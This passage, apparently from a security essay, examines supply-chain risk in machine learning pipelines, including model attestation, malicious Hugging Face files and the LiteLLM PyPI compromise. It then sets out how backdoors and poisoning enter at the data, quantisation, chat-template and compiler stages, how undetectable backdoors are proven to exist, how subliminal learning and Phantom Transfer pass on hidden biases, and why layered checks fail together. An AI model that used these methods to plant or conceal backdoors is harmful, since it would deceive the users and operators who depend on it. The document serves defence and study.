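One response is for the producer to sign both the file and a statement about how it was produced, called an attestation. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using attestations to decide which models to let into a pipeline. Training claims would identify the datasets, the training code and its settings, the installed software, the type of processor and the logs of the run. Release claims would cover the file format, any code inside the file, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions the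 model needs. Each set of claims would include the fingerprint of the file it describes, so nobody could reuse it for another file.

Tan and colleagues describe a "promotion gate", software at the entrance to the pipeline that checks the claims and then allows, quarantines or blocks the file. In their example, a team downloads a model with no identifiable signer, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and records what is missing. The team can then ask for a safer format or proper provenance. If the team has a sealed-off test machine, it can also load the model there, and the gate will block the file if the model tries, for instance, to contact an outside server.

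Cesarano and Monperrus object that existing attestation frameworks only move the problem. The accounting company no longer has to trust the file, but it has to trust whoever signed the claims, and an attacker inside the training environment can obtain valid claims for a poisoned run. That is true, but attestation still improves the company's position because it reduces the number of parties the company has to trust. The company trusts the developer and the developer's signing system, instead of everyone who could have altered the model or its description on the way from the developer, including the hub and anybody who re-uploaded a copy.

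Cesarano and Monperrus suggest a way to narrow this further. Some steps, such as cleaning the data and quantising the finished model, give the same output every time, so a second party can repeat them and compare fingerprints. Only the training in between would depend on attestation. Special processors that sign a record of what they ran could cover that step too. Cesarano and Monperrus say this isn't yet available for the largest training runs, though the accounting company's fine-tuning is a much smaller job.

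Tan and colleagues do not claim to stop an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defences and designs the attack around them. They also acknowledge that their scheme helps only if model producers start issuing attestations, and that subtle backdoors may need task-specific tests. They describe how they would evaluate the gate but have no results yet.

A poisoned model can also come with truthful claims. If the open model's developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned comments, its record of the data would be accurate and the gate would probably let the model in. The record would become useful later, when somebody discovered the poison and needed to find the models trained on it.

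### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the best-known model hub. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models there that ran hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded them (*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*). The attackers exploited file formats, mainly pickle, that can hold program code as well as weights. "Backdoor" in the report's title has its older meaning of remote access to a computer, and the attacks did not depend on the models' learned behaviour.

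JFrog described the 100 models as carrying real, harmful payloads, but said in the same report that most were apparently attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that the trick worked. Some only opened the calculator. One, however, gave an outside server control of the machine. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, which again suggested researchers. JFrog let the server connect to a decoy computer containing fake secrets, but the connection dropped after a day and no commands were sent.

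Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked suspicious ones as unsafe, but people could still download them. JFrog uploaded a test model that got past the scanner. The accounting company couldn't change the hub's policy, but it could accept only files in a format such as safetensors, which Hugging Face developed to store model data safely.

A more recent count suggests that such files are rare. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025 and watched what each did to the computer. They flagged 23 files, about one in 3,400, and confirmed by hand that all were malicious. They left out about 10,800 other files that needed extra software to run. Their method looks for attacks on the computer, so it would miss a poisoned model.

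Digregorio and colleagues also warn against relying on file formats alone. A flaw disclosed in early 2025 let attackers run code through a format meant to be safe, and some of the hub's scanners still missed it weeks later. Even when a file contains only weights, the user still has to trust whoever supplies the code that runs the model.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a library that lets an application switch between language models from different providers. Programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, with added code that stole passwords and access keys.

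The attack started at another company, Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security flaws. After disclosing an earlier breach on 1 March, Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua explaining that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP tampered with Trivy.

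LiteLLM automatically ran Trivy, a scanner it had added for protection, when preparing releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three causes of the breach: all the preparation steps shared one environment, the long-lived passwords for publishing releases were stored there, and LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so its system fetched the latest one. The altered scanner could therefore read the publishing passwords, which gave the attackers a way in.

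FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* describes how one of the company's engineers discovered the malware. The engineer had not deliberately installed LiteLLM, which came with a code editor plugin. A bug made the malware launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led the engineer to investigate. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

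PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says people downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's duration fits the download count better. Over 40 minutes, 119,000 downloads would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 1,700 for all versions together. Over 152 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate. PyPI infers that 40–50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

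Accounts also differ on how the malicious versions got out. Cesarano and Monperrus say the legitimate build system produced malicious code with valid signatures. LiteLLM says its initial evidence suggests attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded straight to PyPI, and FutureSearch likewise found no matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository. On this second account, which is closer to the events, provenance checks would have helped, because anyone who required proof that a release came from the official build would have rejected these two. Schneier on Security's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) similarly calls software inventories and signing tools boring but necessary.

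LiteLLM afterwards compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code they should have come from, and all matched. A model developer that suspected tampering in its last 20 sets of weights would have nothing equivalent to compare them with.

Users could have protected themselves without help from Aqua or LiteLLM. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used pinned versions. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and fingerprint of every package, and a "cooldown" that ignores releases less than, say, three days old. Either would have kept these versions out. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so it needs an exception for them.

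The credential theft affected far more than LiteLLM's direct users. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK estimates 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build pipelines were affected, though CloudSEK says the estimate needs independent verification. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) describes one confirmed victim, Mercor, as a supplier of training data to major AI companies. In a notice to the people affected, Mercor confirmed that an intruder had downloaded personal data. The notice concerns theft, but an intruder who can alter files at such a firm could also poison its customers' training data.

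LiteLLM then separated its build steps, began signing its container images and replaced its long-lived PyPI passwords with short-lived credentials. In October attackers got in again. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) identifies the malicious version as 1.107.0. Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub access tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. An approval step adds little if the same theft lets an attacker both submit and approve a package. A release that goes through the official process with a stolen approval can also carry genuine provenance, which is the danger Cesarano and Monperrus had in mind.

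### Who pays for the weakest link

Aqua's slow replacement of credentials cost other companies far more than it would have cost Aqua to do it faster. The economist Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled this kind of situation. Each party i chooses an effort xᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of it and gains vᵢ if the system stays secure. When security depends on the least careful party,

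payoff to party i = vᵢ × P(min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)) − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system holds. Effort above the lowest level costs money and achieves nothing, so no party wants to exceed it. Each will match the others only until another unit of effort costs more than it is worth to that party. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost stops first, and everyone gets the security which that party chose.

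Suppose P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. A party's preferred level of security is 1 − c/v. If effort costs 1 per unit and the accounting company gains 100 from a secure system, it would like 99% security. A volunteer who maintains one of its packages and gains only 2 would stop at 50%. The system is then 50% secure, and the company has no reason to do better. The best level for the two together is 1 − 2/102, or 98%. The company could refund the volunteer's whole extra cost of reaching 98% and still be more than 40 better off.

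Varian shows that adding parties with different costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because each newcomer may have the highest cost of effort. If all the parties are identical, their number makes no difference and they choose the best level of effort without outside help. The loss of reliability therefore comes from differences between the parties, and there are many such differences in a chain of 11,508 packages, some from large companies and some from volunteers.

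The assumption that the lowest effort determines the security of the whole system fits packages like LiteLLM quite well, because any package on a machine can usually read whatever the user can read. It fits less well if engineers isolate packages from one another or pin old versions. The low value of v for maintainers is also realistic, since a volunteer gains little when the accounting company avoids a breach.

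Other assumptions in Varian's model also fit machine learning pipelines badly. In the model, everyone could do nothing because everyone else does nothing. Varian rules this out by having one party move first and letting the others see what it did, so that they settle on the highest level of effort that the least motivated party will accept. But users of open-source software can seldom see how a maintainer stores passwords. The parties in the model also cannot spend money on limiting their own losses, an option that *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds. Finally, except in a short note on a single attacker facing a single defender, Varian treats failure as chance, whereas TeamPCP went looking for careless suppliers.

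Varian shows that making parties pay for every failure isn't generally enough in the weakest-link case. He proposes that a court set a standard of care and make any party that falls below it pay for the others' losses. This might work against a company like Aqua, but open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and a volunteer who faced large damages would probably stop publishing. Funding open-source security work is more practical. Alpha-Omega, an outside funder, already supports the jobs of the two security specialists who handled the LiteLLM incident for PyPI.

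Varian also considers systems whose security depends on the most careful party, like a city with several walls where only the highest wall matters. Detecting malicious packages is closer to this case, because one alert engineer can get a package removed for everybody. A company that waits three days before installing new releases relies on the most alert of the other users instead of the least careful maintainer. It is also free riding, since the wait protects it only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime.

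## Why a check at one stage can miss what was done at another

A company that cannot supervise its suppliers can still check what they deliver, and check it again after each of its own steps. Defence in depth across a pipeline relies on these repeated checks, and assumes that a later check can find a fault that an earlier one missed. In machine learning, the fault often persists in a form that the later check cannot recognise, because training turns text into weights and compiling turns weights into a program.

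### Support tickets that become weights

An access rule protects the accounting company's support tickets only as files. McGraw and colleagues warned that users may still extract what training has built into the model's weights. This doesn't require opening the files, so the access rule doesn't prevent it even when it works perfectly.

McGraw and colleagues also advise cutting off the system's access to training data once training is over. That protects the files from later intruders but doesn't change the weights, so in effect everyone who can question the assistant still has some access to every ticket. Deleting a file doesn't change the weights either. If a customer asks the company to erase a ticket, the sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which McGraw and colleagues describe as expensive and often infeasible.

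Conventional software limits how far the effects of a change spread by dividing a program into parts with narrow connections between them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) explains why learned components are hard to separate this way, summarising the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A model mixes its inputs, so if one input changes, retraining may alter how much the model relies on all the others. Changes to the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect.

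A programmer can add a payroll module to the company's accounting software without changing the invoice module. But if the company adds forum threads about payroll to its assistant's fine-tuning data, the assistant's answers about invoices may change too, because the same weights produce both. McGraw and colleagues list entangled data as a risk and mention a well-known classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. Someone who checked its training pictures one at a time could have found every label correct, because the problem was in the collection as a whole and appeared only in the trained model.

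### Where attacks enter and which checks can detect them

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) includes a diagram of the pipeline that marks where an attacker could insert a backdoor and where a defender could look for one. It then classifies published attacks by both. The table below does something similar for the accounting company, assuming it runs five checks. "Perhaps" means that a check examines the right material but may still miss the attack.

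| Where the attack enters | Filter on training data | Review of training code | Audit of the weights before quantising | Fingerprint of the downloaded model | Tests of the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No | Only with the trigger |
| Training code | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Only with the trigger |
| Weights, swapped after release | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Only with the trigger |
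| Quantising step | No | No | No | No | Only with the trigger |
| Compiler | No | No | No | No | Only with the trigger |
| Serving software | No | No | No | Perhaps | Only with the trigger |

An attack through the training code can leave the data untouched. Clifford and colleagues describe one that only changes the order in which the training program reads its examples. Because every example is clean, a data filter would not detect the attack. Its success rate averaged 45% and ranged from 16% to 91%.

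*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack on the quantising step. The attacker tampers with the part of the quantising tool that rounds the weights, and doesn't need to see the model beforehand. A company that runs a clean model through the tool gets back one with a backdoor, so auditing the original weights wouldn't reveal it.

Two attacks target the serving stage. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack through the template that arranges a user's words into the form a model expects. An altered template gives the model the same text as a clean one until a trigger appears. The model file containing the altered template passed every automated security scan on the largest platform for open models. A fingerprint of that file would reveal a template altered after publication, but it would not help if the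 publisher was the attacker. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) attacks image generators through the software that supplies their random numbers, leaving the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release.

Depth is the number of checks that cover a given kind of attack, which the table shows along each row. The columns show only how many kinds of attack each check covers. Suppose each of the five checks stops 90% of the attacks it is able to detect. If all five could detect a particular attack and they failed independently, it would get through 0.001% of the time. If only one could detect it, it would get through 10% of the time, ten thousand times as often, even though the company runs the same five checks. Checks that can detect the same kind of attack may also miss the same examples of it.

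The safetensors file format protects against code hidden in a model file but, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, not against malicious behaviour in the model itself. A company that adopts it and also scans files for malware has two layers of defence against hidden code but none against a backdoor in the weights.

A single check at the end of the pipeline, shown in the last column of the table, can cover attacks from every stage, which is why the earlier arithmetic favoured it. But its success against backdoors can depend on whether the testers know the trigger. A test that stops nine in ten backdoor attacks when they know it may stop almost none otherwise.

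### A backdoor added by the compiler

Clifford and colleagues built ImpNet to show what an attacker could do at the compiling stage. They altered TVM, a widely used compiler for machine learning models, so that it added a backdoor to the models it compiled. The backdoor responded to its trigger every time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. An audit of the training data, the training code or the weights would not have found the backdoor, because it did not exist until the compiler ran.

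Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can put a backdoor into a conventional program whose source code is clean. Clifford and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do the same to a machine learning model by publishing models that are already compiled, distributing a tampered copy of a compiler, or offering the developers of a genuine compiler code that supports a new chip but also inserts the backdoor.

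If the model takes images, the company probably could not find the backdoor by testing the compiled model, because even a defender who knew the style of trigger would have to search 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. The text trigger is much easier to find. Ordinary testing would miss it, since it did not occur once in all of Wikipedia, but there are fewer than 5 million possibilities. Clifford and colleagues say only that this would "fend off a casual defender". A determined defender who knew the style could try every possibility on a small model.

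The company could also reverse-engineer the compiled program. When Clifford and colleagues did this with Ghidra, a tool for analysing programs without their source code, they found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. The names of the added functions were a clue, but an attacker who distributes compiled models could remove them. The researchers think only someone who already knows exactly what the attack looks like could detect the backdoor this way.

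They then considered the main types of existing defence. Filtering the training data and repairing the weights don't help, since the attack touches neither. A signature doesn't help if the signer unknowingly used a tampered compiler. Compressing an image or adding random noise to it might disable this version of the trigger, although a better-designed trigger could probably survive. The company could run every input twice, once with noise, and compare the answers, but this doubles the cost of serving. Reading the compiler's source code line by line would work only if the attacker had put the backdoor there, and few people read code that closely.

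Clifford and colleagues conclude that some backdoors, including ImpNet, can be detected reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. They base this mainly on reasoning about what each defence examines, and did not run the defences against ImpNet. The reasoning is convincing for checks on data and weights, but less so for defences based on noise and compression. They advise refusing compiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify, and establishing provenance for every step, which in practice would mean attesting both compilation and training.

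### Models that change when an official compiler runs

ImpNet needs a tampered compiler, but *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can backdoor a model using an official, unmodified compiler.

Compilers make models faster by combining and reordering calculations, which changes how the results are rounded. Chen and colleagues first measured the effect on normal models. On 100 randomly chosen inputs per model, compilation changed the outputs by less than one part in a million and never changed the final answer. Engineers therefore treat the two versions as equivalent. But testing a sample of inputs, however large, can't establish that the versions agree on every input, and an attacker needs them to disagree only when the trigger is present.

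The researchers prepared six image classifiers whose backdoors would become active only after compilation. They used three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer about as often as random guessing would. Four backdoor detectors gave these models scores similar to those of clean models, while a more conventional backdoor stood out. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of inputs, depending on the combination. On ordinary pictures, the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time.

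An attacker can even target one combination of compiler and hardware. In one test, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time when PyTorch compiled the model for the graphics card, but no better than chance in the other five combinations. If the accounting company's engineers compiled such a model for their office computers and tested it there, they would learn nothing useful about the version on the rented machines.

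In the models of Chen and colleagues, the attacker changes the weights, but an audit of the weights finds nothing and the effect appears two stages later. In ImpNet, by contrast, the weights are clean and only the compiling step is at fault. Checking each stage as the material passes through it could catch ImpNet but would miss a model like those of Chen and colleagues.

The obvious remedy is to test the version that the company will serve. Chen and colleagues ran their four detectors only on uncompiled models, so they did not test this remedy. Testing a compiled model may be awkward, because it usually lacks the functions for tracing how an answer depends on the input. The team also tried fine-tuning the models further before compilation. On three of them, this cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models.

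Most of these models were small image classifiers, but the attack also worked 99% of the time on two language models that classify text, BERT and RoBERTa. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) extends the idea to large language models. The attacker publishes a model or an adapter that behaves normally when an auditor runs it in the usual unoptimised mode. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a trigger and a standard speed optimisation is on. Companies often switch on such optimisations only when they start serving the model.

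Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They compiled 100 image models that were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and in 31 of them found a pattern that changed the compiled model's answer at least 80% of the time. One model they studied had more than 220 million downloads. These results are weaker evidence of danger than the planted backdoors, because rounding can change an answer only when the model's top two answers are almost tied, and the patterns were fairly large, so ordinary users would seldom come across them. The results do show that a compiled model is only approximately the same as the original, even when nobody has tampered with it.

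### Backdoors that no test can find

All these attacks got past particular detectors, so somebody might still build a better one. But cryptographers have proved that for some models a better detector is impossible.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to alter a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants, even though the bank can test the model however it likes before using it.

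Suppose first that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, which researchers call black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the firm can put a backdoor into any model so that the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the clean and altered models differ. They showed that finding one would be as hard as forging a digital signature.

With white-box access, the bank also sees every weight and all the training data. This makes a backdoor harder for the firm to hide. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can and more. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that hiding a backdoor is still possible in two simple kinds of network. The firm uses the agreed data and the agreed training program, and tampers only with the random numbers the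 program starts from. No efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this white-box result is narrow, covering only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general. Another group has since extended the result to some language models, but with a cryptographic technique that is far too inefficient to use.

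Goldwasser and colleagues had ruled out efficient tests, which left open the possibility that somebody with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for networks with many layers, honest and backdoored models can be so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power does little to help a tester who sees all the weights tell them apart.

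They measure the likeness by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that honest and backdoored training give to any set of possible models, such as all those that a particular test would flag. If this distance is ε, and a tester receives either kind of model with equal probability, then for every possible test

chance of a correct verdict ≤ ½ × (1 + ε)

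If the first layer of the network reduces n numbers to m, ε is roughly √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A layer that reduced a million numbers to 100 would have an ε of about 0.01, so no test could be right more than about 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

The theorem applies only to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer compresses the input with random weights from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
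- The remaining layers preserve distances fairly well, so a small change in what they receive cannot cause a huge change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer must also be malicious, because planting the backdoor means choosing the first layer's weights together with the secret. The trainer can then take any input and produce a quite different one that the model treats as almost identical. That might let an intruder match somebody else's entry in a recognition system, but the theorem doesn't show how to make a chatbot obey a hidden command. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find any such pair of inputs. In one of the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, an outsider could do better than the holder of the key.

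Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the idea on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Their first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, so by the approximate formula a test could be right up to 79% of the time. They leave the exact figure for realistic sizes to future work. In separate experiments on single layers, the planted secret worked hundreds of millions of times better than anything three search methods could find, but the statistical guarantee no longer holds at that strength. They think efficient tests would probably still fail, though they have not proved it.

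These theorems rule out a program that could take any model from any trainer and certify that it has no backdoor, but ordinary inspection can still be useful. The accounting company's language model doesn't meet the first constraint, because training adjusts its first layer. The attacker who edits forum threads is also much weaker than the malicious firm, having no control over the architecture or the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because statistical methods for finding them already exist. An audit that finds a backdoor is still informative to the company, but one that finds nothing is less reassuring the more control the supplier had over training.

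Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defences that don't depend on detecting a backdoor. A client could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the training correctly, using random numbers the supplier didn't choose. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training. Adding noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, unless the attacker has allowed for that much noise. Further training is also unreliable, because the paper's signature-based backdoors can survive it.

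### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Data checks can also miss what was done at an earlier stage. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the set-up that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a "teacher" model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, and it sometimes says "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

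A filter that looks for cats could not find anything in those numbers, because the trait reaches the student through slight differences in which numbers the teacher picks. In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student started from the same model, but the effect fell almost to zero when researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A likely explanation is that models with the same starting weights share accidental associations, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also shifts the student's other preferences toward the teacher's.

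Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It was weak when they trained very small or very large adapters, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training, 19.9% with a different prompt, and 12.9% with none. When the training prompt called the model ChatGPT, the trained model named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's own prompt.

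They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. But the same fragility can also cause a defender's tests to miss the behaviour. Testers who used Qwen's own prompt on that last model would have seen no sign of the fondness for wolves. The accounting company is short of processors, so it would probably train an adapter.

Later work found exceptions to some of the limits. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) found that a teacher model can pass traits to a student through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text expresses the opposite view. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student may pick up a related trait as well as the teacher's own. In its tests with 30 favourite colours, the effects clustered among similar hues. A test for one preference could therefore miss related preferences that the student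 picked up.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hidden bias can pass between models that don't share a starting model. The poisoned data were short, sensible answers to everyday requests, written by a model with a hidden bias in favour of a person, country or religion. The bias passed to students from other model families, though unevenly. Models trained on clean data never named Ronald Reagan when asked about their favourites. After training on data that favoured him, a Llama model named him in 74% of answers, a Qwen model in 96% and a newer Gemma model in only 6%.

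Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One used a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. Another rewrote every answer in different words. They also trained a classifier on examples of the poison to sort answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Audits of the trained model sometimes revealed the attack, but they were less successful when the model showed the preference only after a password.

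An outsider would find this attack harder than the one Souly and colleagues studied, because its success depended on the percentage of poisoned answers, while theirs depended on the number of poisoned documents. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 among 10,000, and most of the experiments used only poisoned answers. Somebody posting on a forum could hardly supply such a large share, but an agency that supplies all of the company's sample answers could.

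Detection has since improved a little. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared the suspect answers with clean ones and looked for topics the wording leaned towards. They scored the method with a correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect identification and 0 is guessing. The score was 0.83 when they knew which model had written the poisoned answers and 0.46 when they didn't. A record of where the data came from would therefore make the data check more effective.

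Every time the accounting company updates its assistant, it fine-tunes the same open model again, partly on conversations with the previous version. This meets the original condition of a shared starting model. If the previous version had a hidden preference, the next one might inherit it from answers no reviewer would object to, even if the company had since deleted the data that first caused it. None of these experiments tested such a loop, and mixing in plenty of other text would probably weaken the effect. The company could reduce the risk by recording which version wrote each answer, so that when it withdraws a model it can also withdraw everything that model wrote.

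## When extra layers fail together

Suppose the accounting company puts two classifiers between strangers and its customers' records, one to check each incoming question and one to check each outgoing answer. Both can detect attempts to get somebody else's tax details, so they are real layers, unlike checks that cannot detect an attack at all. If each misses 10% of these attempts, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate (the share of attacks that every layer lets through) of 1%.

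That figure assumes the second classifier does as well on attacks that fooled the first as on attacks in general. It will often do worse, because whatever made an attack hard for the first classifier to recognise can also make it hard for the second.

### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation of their misses. Statisticians calculate the correlation of two yes-or-no events by taking the rate at which both happen, subtracting p₁p₂, and dividing by the square root shown here. The formula only rearranges that definition, so it is exact whatever makes the layers fail. With both miss rates at 10%, the square root comes to 0.09.

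| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between two layers' failures nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through both, compared with independent failures. If the correlation is negative, each layer tends to catch what the other misses, so fewer attacks get through than with independent failures.

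The correlation between two layers' misses can also understate how much they fail together, because it can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 30%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.51. At that value, every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the worse one.

The more layers there are, the more we can underestimate the risk of them all failing together by assuming that they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

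### One cause that defeats every layer

A single event can disable several layers at once. Engineers call such an event a common cause. For example, an intruder with the password to the accounting company's cloud account could switch off both classifiers.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, proves a limit on what extra layers can guarantee in this situation. Let γ be the chance of the shared failure. If the layers are independent whenever it doesn't happen, then

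joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In the worst case, every layer misses the attack when a shared failure happens. The rest of the time, the layers fail independently, so their miss rates multiply. With a 2% chance of a shared failure, three layers that each otherwise miss 10% of attacks have a combined miss rate of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, compared with 0.1% without the shared failure. A fourth layer lowers the total only to 2.01%, and no number of further layers can bring it below 2%. Reducing the chance of the shared failure to 0.5% would lower the miss rate of the original three layers to 0.6%.

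A floor like this is easy to overlook when testing layers in pairs, because the misses of any two layers in the example have a correlation of only about 0.15. The formula gives an upper limit, since some layers may survive the event, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of γ. Eslamimehr proposes estimating γ from test attacks.

Copied code can also be a shared cause of failure. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, disclosed in November 2025, describes the same dangerous flaw in several programs for serving models. The firm's researchers first noticed it in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, which received messages over a network and unpacked them with pickle, the format behind many of the malicious files on Hugging Face. Anyone who could reach the connection might therefore have taken over the machine.

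According to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ*, Meta issued a formal notice of the Llama flaw, CVE-2024-50050, and replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format. The researchers then found the same or nearly the same code in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and in vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max. Programmers had copied some files line by line from one project to another. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, which suggests assessors disagreed about its severity.

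Suppose the accounting company had served its assistant with vLLM and its answer classifier with SGLang, to keep a flaw in one program from exposing the other. One technique might still have worked against both, because both contained the copied code. A firewall that kept strangers away from those connections would have been a better second layer, because it would not have contained that code.

### Programs that separate authors wrote

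Software engineers met the same problem decades ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority answer. The engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310's wings, with an automatic disconnection if the two disagreed.

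In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had checked with particular care.

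Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from one university failed together with programs from the other, so shared teaching does not explain the overlap.

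The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. About half of the faults involved more than one program. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

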